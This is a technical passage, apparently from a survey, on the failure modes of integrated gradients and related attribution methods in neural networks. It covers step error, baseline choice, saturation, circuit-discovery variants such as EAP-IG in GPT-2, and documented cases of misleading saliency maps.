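With 10 steps, the points nearest the slope are at 0.1 and 0.2, where the gradient is only 0.009. With 20 steps, one point is in the middle of the slope, where the gradient is 50, and the sum applies that value to a twentieth of the path.

The completeness gap is the sum of the computed scores minus the actual change in the target score, f(x) − f(x′). Calculating it takes at most two extra forward passes, and a large gap means that the sum needs more steps. In this example, the error can also change the ranking. If a second token adds 0.1x₂ to f, the 10-step sum gives token 2 a score 50 times that of token 1, although token 1's exact score is ten times that of token 2.

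A small gap does not prove that the individual scores are right, because their errors can cancel. For σ(200(x₁ − 0.15)) − σ(200(x₂ − 0.15)), the exact scores are 1 and −1. Ten steps give 0.002 and −0.002. The gap is still zero, because these scores sum to zero and the actual change in output is also zero. Doubling the steps and comparing the scores token by token would expose the error, since 20 steps give 2.50 and −2.50.

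Applying IG to the log-odds of f instead of f itself can remove the problem. The log-odds are 200(α − 0.15), which is linear in α, so a single step gives the exact IG score of 200. This works when the steep part comes from the output softmax, but not when it comes from an attention softmax inside the network.

### How the path and the baseline divide the total

Even when the integral is computed exactly, integrated gradients guarantees only that the attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline. Zhuo and Ge (2024) illustrate this in *IG²* with the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 3. On the straight path, x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so small changes in x₂ have no effect, and x₁ receives an attribution of 3 while x₂ receives 0. Other paths between the same two points can divide the total differently.

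| Path from (0, 0) to (3, 3) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Raise x₁, then x₂ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Raise x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three satisfy completeness. Zhuo and Ge consider the zero for x₂ counterintuitive, and their own method gives x₂ a nonzero score by bending the path and ending it at (0, 1). Moving the baseline to (0, 1) but keeping the path straight would still give x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ would be larger than x₂ − 1 all along the path. Whether zero is wrong depends on what the score is meant to measure. Occlusion also gives x₂ a score of 0, since removing it leaves the output at 3. But a zero score does not show that x₂ would hold the output at 2 if x₁ were absent.

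*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that IG can give important tokens too little credit when its path lies in a flat region. The path cannot be flat throughout if the output differs between its two ends. The missing credit must therefore have gone to other tokens, so the error can affect the tokens' ranking as well as the size of their scores. HETA combines gradients with second derivatives and the effect of masking each token. Second derivatives help little on a wide plateau, as in attribution patching, but masking can move the input off it.

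A token's score also depends on how far its vector is from the baseline, so a token identical to the baseline scores zero however the model uses it. For example, if the baseline is a padding token or a space, any padding or spaces in the prompt get no attribution. *LIG* (2026), which applies IG within single transformer layers, has the same problem when it uses a token's own vector as the reference. The token's contribution to itself is then always zero, so the method has to estimate it in another way.

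*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models that generate text from left to right never learn to treat a zero vector or padding token as missing information. The paper applies IG to a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so the mask token's embedding is a natural baseline. The points between this baseline and the input are less natural, because masking replaces a token entirely, while IG blends every token with the mask in the same proportion.

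### Large gradients on flat stretches

Flat parts of the path can also contribute a large share of the IG scores. Miglani and colleagues measured this share in three image classifiers in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. For each image, they found α*, the first point on the path where the logit of the labelled class had completed 90% of its total change. They split the integral into Left IG, from the baseline to α*, and Right IG, from α* to the image. By completeness, the Left IG scores sum to 90% of the change in the logit and the Right IG scores to 10%.

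The individual Right IG scores were nevertheless larger overall. The table gives averages over 2,500 ImageNet images, with a zero baseline and 200 steps. The norm of a map is the square root of the sum of its squared scores, and a cosine similarity of 1 means two maps are proportional.

| Measure | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Norm of Right IG ÷ norm of Left IG | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
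| The same ratio with the split at 99% | 1.57 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Cosine similarity, Left IG and Right IG | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, Left IG and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, Right IG and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

In all three classifiers, the full map resembled Right IG more than Left IG. When f is flat along the path, the products of displacement and gradient add up to nearly zero over all pixels, but individual products can still be large because positive and negative ones cancel. Miglani and colleagues found that the gradients on the flat stretch were smaller than on the steep one but far from zero. In Inception-v3, the flat stretch covered 72% of the path on average, so these smaller gradients were summed over a longer distance.

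Two further tests indicated that the contributions from the flat stretch were less informative. The first removed pixels in order of their scores, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area indicates a more faithful ranking. The second measured how much each map changed, relative to its size, when the image changed slightly. A smaller value indicates a more stable map.

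| Classifier | Faithfulness: Left, full, Right | Sensitivity: Left, full, Right |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284, 0.249, 0.157 | 0.534, 0.571, 0.671 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171, 0.146, 0.088 | 0.771, 0.807, 0.915 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142, 0.128, 0.081 | 0.597, 0.712, 0.896 |

Left IG did better than full IG on both measures every time, although its advantage in faithfulness was only 11% to 17%. Miglani and colleagues suggest plotting the output and the gradients along the path, and comparing full IG with Left IG when the part of the path where the output is flat contributes a lot.

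Dropping the flat stretch can also discard real effects. Take

f = σ(40(x₁ − 0.2)) + 3x₂ − 3x₃

with every input at 1 and every baseline at 0. Tokens 2 and 3 cancel at every point on the path, so f is flat after about α = 0.3. Occlusion and full IG both give scores of 1, 3 and −3. Left IG stops at α = 0.255 and gives 0.90, 0.76 and −0.76, which wrongly puts token 1 first. The gradients on the flat stretch are large here because two tokens have large opposing effects. The image tests suggest that noise mattered more in those classifiers, but they do not show that the same is true of language models, where one word can easily support an answer while another counts against it.

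The choice between logits and probabilities also affects how much the flat stretch contributes. Miglani and colleagues used logits and note that explaining probabilities would introduce the confidence factor p(1 − p). If the probability levels off at 0.99, the factor is about 0.01 and suppresses the gradients on the flat stretch. If the probability levels off at 0.5, the factor is at its maximum of 0.25, so the flat stretch gains weight relative to the rest of the path. Explaining the probability therefore reduces the noise only for confident predictions. It also concentrates the change in output in a shorter part of the path, which requires more steps.

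### Scaling embeddings towards zero

In a transformer, the usual zero baseline may itself squeeze most of the change into a short part of the path. Let r be the root mean square of an embedding's entries. When IG scales the embedding x by α, RMSNorm turns it into

αx/√(α²r² + ε)

where ε is the small constant in the normalisation. If r = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the result has 90% of its full length at α = 0.0065. From there on, the first attention layer receives almost the same vectors as it does from the actual prompt, although more than 99% of the path remains. With r = 0.1, the same point comes at α = 0.065, so the effect is weaker in models with small embeddings.

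Such an early jump is hard to sample. With r = 1, a right-hand sum captures 0.005 of the change in length with 20 steps, 0.11 with 100 steps, and only 0.84 even with 1,000 steps.

The effect on the output depends on the architecture. In BERT, the relevance collapse described earlier applies to each token once its scaled embedding is well above √ε in size. If the baseline sets the whole embedding sum to zero, nearly all of a token's IG score then comes from the very start of the path. Gradients there measure the model's response to near-zero vectors, which never occur in real text.

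Most current language models also carry the unnormalised embedding past the first block, so later layers receive roughly αx + b, where b is the first block's output and changes little after the initial jump. If b is much longer than x, the direction of this sum barely changes after that, and most of the change in output should occur near the baseline. If b is much shorter than x, the sum turns towards x early on and then keeps its direction. If the two have similar lengths, the change is spread more evenly. The problem should therefore vary between models, and attention in later layers could add further steep and flat parts.

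The available evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues compared 20-step IG from a zero baseline with an unsigned version of gradient × input, using the raw logit as the target for both. The table shows how far the log-probability fell in the ablation test described earlier, with zero vectors or a padding token as the replacement. Each cell lists IG first, then gradient × input, and a larger fall is better.

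| Model | LAMBADA, zero | IWSLT2017, zero | LAMBADA, padding | IWSLT2017, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19, 1.28 | 1.04, 1.04 | 1.36, 1.61 | 1.27, 1.46 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69, 1.12 | 0.61, 0.77 | 0.77, 1.32 | 0.70, 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71, 1.72 | 1.36, 1.35 | 2.06, 2.06 | 2.08, 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39, 1.39 | 1.12, 1.11 | 1.80, 1.81 | 1.80, 1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69, 1.56 | 0.87, 1.36 | 0.81, 0.80 | 1.02, 1.03 |
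| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50, 1.70 | 1.34, 1.17 | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.42, 0.43 |

IG clearly outperformed gradient × input only once, for Gemma-3 4B on translations. It was level with gradient × input in the Qwen models and far behind in LLaMA-3.2 3B and in Gemma-3 1B with zero vectors. With padding, the gaps in the Gemma models disappeared, whether IG had been ahead or behind, while those in the LLaMA models grew. With zero vectors, the test and the baseline represent a missing token in the same way, so an unsuitable choice of replacement can't explain IG's weak results in that setting.

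Liu and colleagues think attention sinks probably contribute to the shortfall. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the prompt, that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. They report that sinks distort the gradients at small values of α, but their comparison does not separate this effect from noise on flat stretches or from the error of summing over too few steps. Measuring the completeness gap and rerunning the method with several hundred steps would show how much of the shortfall is step error.

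Other tests on language models favour IG. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer a model's behaviour, found IG more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, both in language models and in models that also process images. But IG multiplies the gradient by the displacement and the other two methods do not, so integrating along the path may not explain all of the improvement. IG also beat gradient × input in the masked-text experiments of Madsen and colleagues.

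### Weighting the path by the change in output

One response to noisy flat stretches is to give them less weight. Left IG gives full weight to everything before α* and none to the rest. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, use a continuous weight, the rate at which the output is changing at each point:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf · (df/dα) dα

Where the output is flat along the path, df/dα is zero and the gradients contribute nothing. Sampling the steep part well therefore matters even more, so Walker and colleagues add a procedure for placing the points. It runs the model at evenly spaced points and records the output, then divides the gradient evaluations among the intervals in proportion to how much the output rose in each. In one of their examples, 31 of 50 points fall in the first fifth of the path.

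The same procedure would correct the step error in ordinary IG. For σ(200(α − 0.15)), ten forward passes would show that the whole rise lies between α = 0.1 and α = 0.2. Ten gradients spaced evenly in that interval then give 1.00, a result that otherwise takes 100 steps. But if the points used for the forward passes are too far apart, they can miss a place where the output rises and falls back between two of them.

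On 5,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers, integrated decision gradients (IDG) outperformed IG, Left IG and two curved-path methods in all 12 comparisons. In a smaller comparison on ResNet-101, Walker and colleagues separated the effect of the weighting from that of the sampling. Insertion adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image, so higher scores are better, while deletion removes them from the original, so lower scores are better.

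| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| IG, even steps | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| IG, adaptive steps | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| IDG, even steps | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| IDG, adaptive steps | 0.586 | 0.110 |

The weighting helped more than the sampling, and the two together helped most.

Walker and colleagues also claim that IDG satisfies completeness if the output never decreases along the path, but it does not. Summing the formula over all inputs gives

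Σᵢ IDGᵢ = ∫₀¹ (df/dα)² dα

which generally differs from f(x) − f(x′). In the example with two cancelling tokens, IDG gives scores of 6.67, 3 and −3, which sum to 6.67, although f changes by only 1. The error in their proof comes from changing the variable of integration from α to the output f. A path integral would then need a factor of dα/df, which the proof leaves out. Including it would cancel the weighting and turn IDG back into IG.

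IDG scores can still rank tokens, but their sum can't be used in the usual way to check whether there were enough steps. The ranking can also be wrong. In the same example, IDG ranks token 1 first, as Left IG does, although removing token 2 changes the output three times as much. If the output decreases along part of the path, df/dα is negative there and reverses the sign of every gradient, so a token that is lowering the output gains a positive contribution. A language model's logits may well rise and fall repeatedly as the embeddings grow from zero. The published tests cover only image classifiers.

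### Paths that depend on the model

Another approach is to choose a path that avoids the flat stretch. Zhuo and Ge observe that moving along the path there barely changes the output. Their method, IG², starts at the actual input and takes a reference example from another class, such as a different type of question. Each step moves the current point in the direction that most quickly reduces the distance between the model's internal representations of that point and of the reference. The final point becomes the baseline. To compute the attribution, IG² multiplies the model's gradient at each point by the step taken there and adds up the results.

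With small enough steps, the scores satisfy completeness relative to the new baseline. Because this baseline is constructed for the particular input and reference, the scores explain a different contrast from ordinary IG. In a text model, the baseline's embeddings generally do not belong to any real word.

Zhuo and Ge tested a text classifier on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they require. Their comparison includes Expected IG, which keeps the straight path but samples its baselines from the training data. Higher addition scores and lower deletion scores are better.

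| Method | ImageNet: addition, deletion | TREC: addition, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.467, 0.209 | 0.909, 0.189 |
| IG | 0.476, 0.205 | 0.937, 0.159 |
| Expected IG | 0.557, 0.116 | 0.940, 0.141 |
| IG² | 0.656, 0.115 | 0.942, 0.140 |

On images, IG² did much better than Expected IG in the addition test, but on text it was ahead by only 0.002 and 0.001. Expected IG got most of the improvement over ordinary IG by changing only the baseline, so there is little sign that the curved path helped with these questions.

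### Integrated gradients for circuits in GPT-2

The clearest gains in language models come from research on circuits. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to the connection from one component, u, to another, v. If z_u is u's output on the original prompt, z′_u its output on a contrasting prompt, and L the loss, the estimate is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

where the gradient is with respect to v's input on the original prompt. It has the same blind spot as gradient × input when the loss is flat on the original prompt.

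Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replace this gradient with an average. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages ∇_v L over the runs. Five blends were enough in their tests. The contrasting prompt is also a more natural baseline than zero because its embeddings are of ordinary size, so the normalised vectors do not jump in length as soon as the path leaves the baseline. The method also works when L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output, even though the gradient of that divergence is exactly zero on the original prompt.

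Unlike IG for input tokens, EAP-IG only approximates a path integral for each connection. The token embeddings change linearly along the path, but the output of u generally does not, so the fixed difference z′_u − z_u only roughly matches how that output changes. Interpolating the component outputs themselves takes longer, and Hanna and colleagues found that a method that does this performed about as well as EAP-IG.

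They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections. For each method, they built circuits from high-scoring connections and set all the others to their values from the contrasting prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if it performs the task as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the full model on the contrasting prompt.

- For subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet … are"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP undervalued the connection from the embeddings to the first block of neurons, which is essential for the task.
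- For naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other … gems"), EAP-IG was also far ahead. With 2,000 connections, EAP's circuit was only about half faithful, while EAP-IG with the Kullback–Leibler divergence had found a fully faithful one.
- For naming a capital's country, EAP-IG was ahead by at least 0.2, and for choosing a year later than a given one, by about 0.1.
- On a task about gender stereotypes, EAP and EAP-IG did about equally well, and both were slightly behind exact patching.
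- For choosing between two names, as in the "Michael and Jessica" prompt, both levelled off at about 0.6 with the logit difference as the target, while exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

Hanna and colleagues also checked whether EAP-IG's scores were closer than EAP's to those from exact patching. Their linear correlation with the exact scores was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than EAP's. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and across all connections EAP's ranking agreed better with the exact one. EAP-IG's advantage was in the top 50 or so connections. Averaging along the path corrected some of the misrankings that mattered most, but it did not bring the whole ranking closer to the perturbation result. EAP-IG may not match exact patching more closely than EAP does, because it changes the whole prompt gradually, whereas exact patching changes one connection at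 a time.

#### An adaptive path for the same circuits

The straight path between two prompts can also contain flat stretches. *EAP-GP* finds that, for one connection in the task about choosing between names, the gradient is close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. Points in these stretches dilute the informative ones in a five-point average. EAP-GP therefore builds its path as IG² does, starting from the original activation and repeatedly moving in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output with the contrasting activation.

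The table below shows the percentage faithfulness of circuits that keep about 2.5% of the connections. Each cell lists the scores for EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP, in that order.

| Task | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between names | 56.9, 62.5, 80.1 | 62.4, 69.5, 72.9 | 82.3, 81.3, 83.0 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 75.9, 84.6, 96.1 | 96.2, 98.8, 98.4 | 97.5, 99.0, 98.6 |
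| Gender stereotypes | 90.1, 91.0, 91.1 | 88.7, 91.4, 92.9 | 99.7, 100, 100 |
| Capital and country | 60.5, 91.6, 93.7 | 75.5, 84.2, 87.4 | 80.7, 89.3, 92.4 |
| Word category | 45.6, 55.6, 67.2 | 61.1, 69.9, 79.6 | 86.5, 88.7, 93.6 |
| Later year | 96.4, 99.5, 99.0 | 91.6, 94.0, 97.9 | 98.5, 98.6, 99.1 |

EAP-GP's largest advantage in the table is 17.6 points over EAP-IG in GPT-2 Small, but the advantage shrinks to 1.6 points on the same task in GPT-2 XL. For word categories, the advantage falls from 11.6 to 4.9 points.

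Across all the circuit sizes in the paper, EAP-GP had the highest faithfulness in 33 of 42 comparisons in GPT-2 Small, 35 of 40 in Medium and 31 of 40 in XL, where it also tied for highest three times. EAP-IG was highest in most of the others, including the larger circuits for subject–verb agreement in both Medium and XL. Plain EAP was highest once, on gender stereotypes in GPT-2 Small, with 80.0% against 78.9% for EAP-GP and 73.9% for EAP-IG. EAP-GP was never more than 1.5 points behind the best method, and without margins of error, differences that small mean little. For the later-year task in GPT-2 Small, the paper gives two sets of results for the same circuit size, with EAP-GP ahead in one and EAP-IG ahead in the other.

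EAP-GP's formula leaves it unclear why the method performs better. IG² multiplies each gradient by the step taken at that point, as a path integral requires. EAP-GP instead averages the gradients along its curved path and multiplies the average by the straight-line difference between the two activations, so completeness does not hold. Its steps also have a fixed length, and nothing ensures that the path reaches the contrasting activation. With a true integral, more steps would bring the scores closer to a fixed value, but using more than five sometimes made EAP-GP's circuits less faithful. The paper attributes this to unstable gradients near the end of the path.

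EAP-GP also takes nearly five times as long as EAP-IG, 233 seconds versus 50 on the task of choosing between names in GPT-2 Small. In that time, EAP-IG could average over more than 20 blends instead of five. A comparison at equal running time would show whether the curved path works better than a more densely sampled straight path.

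## Documented cases of misleading saliency maps

To show that a saliency map is misleading, researchers need evidence from outside the map, such as an intervention on the input or a model whose workings they already know. To show that saturation is the cause, they also need evidence that the output is flat around the input. Few published cases include both kinds of evidence.

### A camera in an image classifier

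In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) computed a saliency map for a photograph that Inception, a 22-layer image classifier, had assigned to the class "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. For each pixel, they added up the absolute values of that probability's gradient over the three colour channels, without multiplying by the pixel's brightness. Most of the highlighted pixels were to the left of the camera or above it.

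To check whether the network had relied on these surroundings, they blacked out the areas to the left of the camera and above it. The probability rose to 0.9966, and most of the high-gradient pixels in the altered picture were still outside the camera. They concluded that the areas were irrelevant to the prediction and that the gradient had failed to measure importance.

Blacking out the surroundings raised the log-odds of "reflex camera" from 5.07 to 5.67 and cut the total probability of all other classes by almost half, from 0.0062 to 0.0034. The surroundings therefore did not support the prediction, but it is too strong to call them irrelevant. They may have been mild evidence against "reflex camera", and a map of absolute gradients shows evidence against a class in the same way as evidence for it.

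The confidence factor shrinks every pixel's gradient equally, so high confidence cannot explain why the wrong pixels stood out. A second experiment on the same photograph gives better evidence of saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues multiplied all the pixel values by α, from 0 for a black image to 1 for the original. At low α, the gradients were large and were highest on the camera. As α increased, the average absolute gradient fell to nearly zero and the region above the camera gained importance. The ranking of the pixels therefore changed along with the size of their scores.

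The probability of the top class levelled off in the scaling curves for all thirty randomly chosen images, even when the final probability was well below 1. For most images, it did so by a scaling factor of about α = 0.2. The logits levelled off too, so the output softmax was not the only cause. Inside the network, the activations for a dimmed image soon became almost the same as those for the original as α increased. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 neurons, the cosine distance between the two was below 0.01 once α exceeded 0.6.

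A flat scaling curve shows only that brightening the whole image has little effect, since large positive and negative pixel scores can cancel. For the camera image, cancellation is an unlikely explanation because the average absolute gradient is small. The published curves for the other images do not show whether their pixel scores cancel.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features shrink only when the network has learned those features well and the input is far from the decision boundary. That would explain why an accurate network can be saturated, even though saturation is known to hinder training.

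Two larger tests favoured integrated gradients (IG) over the plain gradient. In a sample of 150 images, blacking out the 5,000 top-ranked pixels, a tenth of the image, lowered the score more with IG's ranking than with the gradient's. In 82 of 100 images with a hand-drawn box around the object, IG placed a larger share of its attribution inside the box than the gradient did, and the average difference over all 100 was 8.4 percentage points. However, IG multiplies by pixel brightness and the gradient maps did not, so the tests do not show how much of the gain came from avoiding saturation.

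### Next-word predictions in an LSTM

The same paper includes a long short-term memory network (LSTM) trained as a language model on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Gates with values between 0 and 1 control what enters and leaves the memory. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307.

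| Word | Integrated gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| the | −0.1814 | 0.0007 |
| shareholders | −0.1363 | −0.0021 |
| claimed | 0.1890 | 0.0054 |
| more | 0.6609 | −0.0009 |
| Sum | 0.5322 | 0.0031 |

Integrated gradients (IG) ranks "more" first by a wide margin. The gradient gives it a slightly negative score and ranks it third of four, whether scores are compared by signed value or by magnitude.

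The model gives this prediction a probability of only 0.5307, so the confidence factor p(1 − p) is 0.249, almost its maximum of 0.25. Switching to log-odds would multiply every gradient by about four, which would bring the gradient for "more" to only −0.004. The flatness must therefore come from the network before its output softmax, or from competition among the other possible words.

The second example is "and N minutes after the ual trading halt came news that the", where "N" stands for a number and "ual" is a company name. The next word is "ual" again, which the model gave a probability of only 0.0062. IG gives the first "ual" the highest score, 0.0042, followed by "after" with 0.0020. The gradient scores are much smaller, and "ual" ranks third, behind "after" and "news".

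A very low probability also makes p(1 − p) small, here about 0.006, so the output softmax causes part of the shrinkage. Dividing out this factor still leaves "ual" with a log-odds score of only 0.008. Neither example depends on a confident prediction.

The strength of this evidence depends on how Sundararajan and colleagues calculated the gradient row, which they do not explain. The gradient for a word is a vector, but they report one signed number per word. They could have taken the dot product with the word's embedding, which gives gradient × input, or added up the gradient's entries. If they took the dot product, the sum of 0.0031 is the slope of the scaling curve at the actual input, and shrinking all the embeddings by 10% would lower the probability of "than" by only about 0.0003. That would confirm that this prediction is flat in the direction of the zero baseline. If they added up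 the entries, the numbers are not in the same units as the IG scores, and the comparison provides little evidence about gradient × input.

They also plotted scaling curves for twenty predictions from this model, each based on ten words. All but one curve started near zero, fluctuated and then flattened near α = 1. The two predictions above follow four and twelve words, so they are not among the twenty, but they probably behave the same way.

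Neither example includes an occlusion test. The argument that the gradient is wrong relies on readers' expectations that "than" often follows "more" and that a company name tends to recur. The scaling curves show saturation in this model, but the error in these two maps is only inferred.

### LSTMs built by hand

Setting a model's weights by hand makes it clear which tokens matter. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) built four networks this way to solve simple tasks on strings of symbols. All the attributions explain a class logit, so the output softmax does not affect them.

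One task is to decide whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", with or without other letters in between. The string "accb" qualifies because of its a and its b, and both instances of c are irrelevant. The first network solves the task with counters. Reading an a raises one counter, which opens a gate. Reading a b then raises a second counter, but only if the gate is open. Let x_a and x_b be 1 when the letter is present and 0 when it is absent. For "accb", the target logit is

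tanh(s · tanh(u x_b)), where s = σ(100 tanh(tanh(u x_a)) − 50)

Here s is the gate, and u is a weight that Hao varied to control saturation. Raising u pushes the tanh functions and the gate further into their flat regions.

Hao presents the results as heat maps. The values in this table follow from the published weights, with a zero baseline. Each cell gives the scores of a and b, in that order.

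| u | Occlusion | Gradient × input | Exact IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.24, 0.31 | 0.49, 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.004, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.000008, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.76, 0.76 | 0, 0.002 | 0.50, 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.76, 0.76 | 0, 0.000002 | 0.50, 0.27 |

Removing either letter brings the logit to zero, so occlusion always gives them equal scores. The gradient × input score for a vanishes first, because a acts only through the gate, which saturates before the tanh that b passes through. At u = 0.8, b already scores 75 times as much as a, and its score stays large until the tanh also saturates. Hao's gradient × input map is blank at u = 8, whereas the IG map is still nonzero at u = 64.

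This case is the most complete demonstration of the problem because the correct explanation is known, the saturation can be adjusted, and the saliency map gets worse as saturation increases. It also shows that saturation can first change the ranking of the tokens and then shrink all their scores to nothing.

Hao reports that the IG maps for u = 8, 16 and 64 look different, although the three networks are almost identical, and takes this as a weakness of IG. The more likely cause is error in the numerical sum that approximates IG, since the exact IG scores at u = 8 and u = 64 agree to at least six decimal places. Because u only multiplies the input, a larger u compresses the same curve into a shorter part of the path. At u = 64, the gate opens at about α = 0.01, where a sum with too few steps would miss it.

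#### Relevance propagation and exact zeros

Hao also tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to each input's contribution. The test used a simpler network that checks whether a string has more a's than b's. The network adds a fixed amount to a counter for each a and subtracts the same amount for each b, so every letter should get a score of the same magnitude.

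After a prefix such as "aabb", the counter is back at zero, and LRP gives all four letters a score of zero. The network's gates have the value σ(m), which is never exactly 1, so lowering m leaves a small remainder in the counter. Hao measured how often such prefixes received scores of zero for every letter on 1,000 random strings.

| m | Gate value σ(m) | Accuracy of the network | Strings with blank prefixes |
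|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 1.000 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 1.000 | 100% | 99.8% |

Saturated gates cause these blanks without making the gradient vanish. LRP passes relevance to the memory in proportion to the value stored there, so it passes none when that value is zero. Gradient × input gave the expected map on this network. The gradient alone, summed over each letter's input dimensions, was zero for every letter because the derivatives for a and b are equal and opposite. A map can therefore be blank because derivatives cancel when software reduces a vector to one number.

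#### Two networks that defeat most methods

A second network solves the letter-pair task with an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. It overwrites its memory at every step, so earlier letters can affect the output only through the gates that select the next state. Those gates are almost perfectly saturated. The gradient × input and LRP scores for the predicted class are therefore nonzero only for the last letter, even if the first letter of the pair came much earlier.

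Occlusion has a different problem here. Replacing a letter with a zero vector empties the memory, which the network treats as the start of a string. Occluding one letter therefore erases everything before it, and that letter's score depends on how the network would classify the letters after it on their own.

Hao compared the methods on both networks by repeatedly deleting the highest-scoring letter and recomputing the scores until no qualifying pair remained. The table gives the average percentage of the string deleted, over 100 random strings, so lower is better.

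| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

The counter network in this test had u = 0.7, where saturation is mild, which helps explain why gradient × input did almost as well as occlusion. Both methods also have trouble with repeated letters. In "aacb", each method gives both "a"s a score of zero, because either one is enough to complete the pair. IG came close to the best possible result on the counter network but was no better than the other gradient methods on the automaton.

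The last network reads a string of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. The correct answer depends on the last unclosed bracket, yet all the gradient methods, including IG, gave every symbol a score of zero. Hao attributes this to the network's large weights, which strongly saturate a tanh function. Saturation at the input is not enough to explain the zero IG scores, because the logit of the correct bracket rises from 0 at the zero baseline to about 0.76 at the actual string, and by completeness exact IG scores must sum to that difference. The sum used to approximate IG must have missed the steep part of the path. Occlusion sometimes highlighted the right bracket, but not consistently.

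Hao's networks show that saturation can produce wrong maps, but not how often it does so in trained models. Hao's networks have a vocabulary of four symbols and weights chosen to make the gates act like switches, while trained networks may rely less on such extreme values.

### Answer tokens after a chain of thought

Flat predictions are common in models that write out their reasoning (chain of thought) before they answer. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, measured this in four models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The study uses ablation rather than gradients to score attention heads for pruning, which means removing the less important parts of a model to make it smaller. It contains no saliency maps of tokens, but it documents how a flat target affects ablation, a perturbation method.

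Mishra scored each attention head by replacing its output with its average and measuring the rise in loss, −log p, on a chosen set of tokens. On the final-answer tokens, the loss before ablation was between 0.00009 and 0.00362, equivalent to typical probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.996. The reasoning usually states the answer first, so the model only has to copy it. Removing the reasoning from the context raised the loss by 1.2 to 1.7.

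| Model | Answer-token loss | Share of total score held by the top head | Accuracy cost of pruning by answer tokens, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 96.9% | 27.6 (18.8 to 37.3) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.00020 | 26.0% | 32.2 (26.4 to 38.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.00009 | 99.6% | −1.1 (−18.6 to 21.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.00362 | 59.8% | 20.5 (−7.4 to 38.4) |

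In the two distilled models, which learned from the output of a larger reasoning model, one attention head out of hundreds accounted for nearly all of the score. A flat loss can produce this concentration by itself. Suppose an answer token has log-odds of 9. Removing a head that contributes 2 to the log-odds raises the loss by 0.0008, while removing one that contributes 15 raises it by 6.0. The second head contributes 7.5 times as much to the log-odds, but removing it raises the loss about 7,600 times as much.

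This exaggerates the gap between the heads without changing their order. In both distilled models, the same head ranked first in all five samples of problems and also when the target was the loss on the reasoning tokens. The order of the other heads was much less reliable. Across the four models, the rank correlation between answer-token and reasoning-token scores was only 0.12 to 0.35.

The last column of the table compares two ways of choosing which heads to prune. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, pruning 40 or 44 of the 336 heads by their answer-token scores left accuracy about 30 points lower than pruning the same number by their reasoning-token scores. The results for the larger models are too noisy to interpret.

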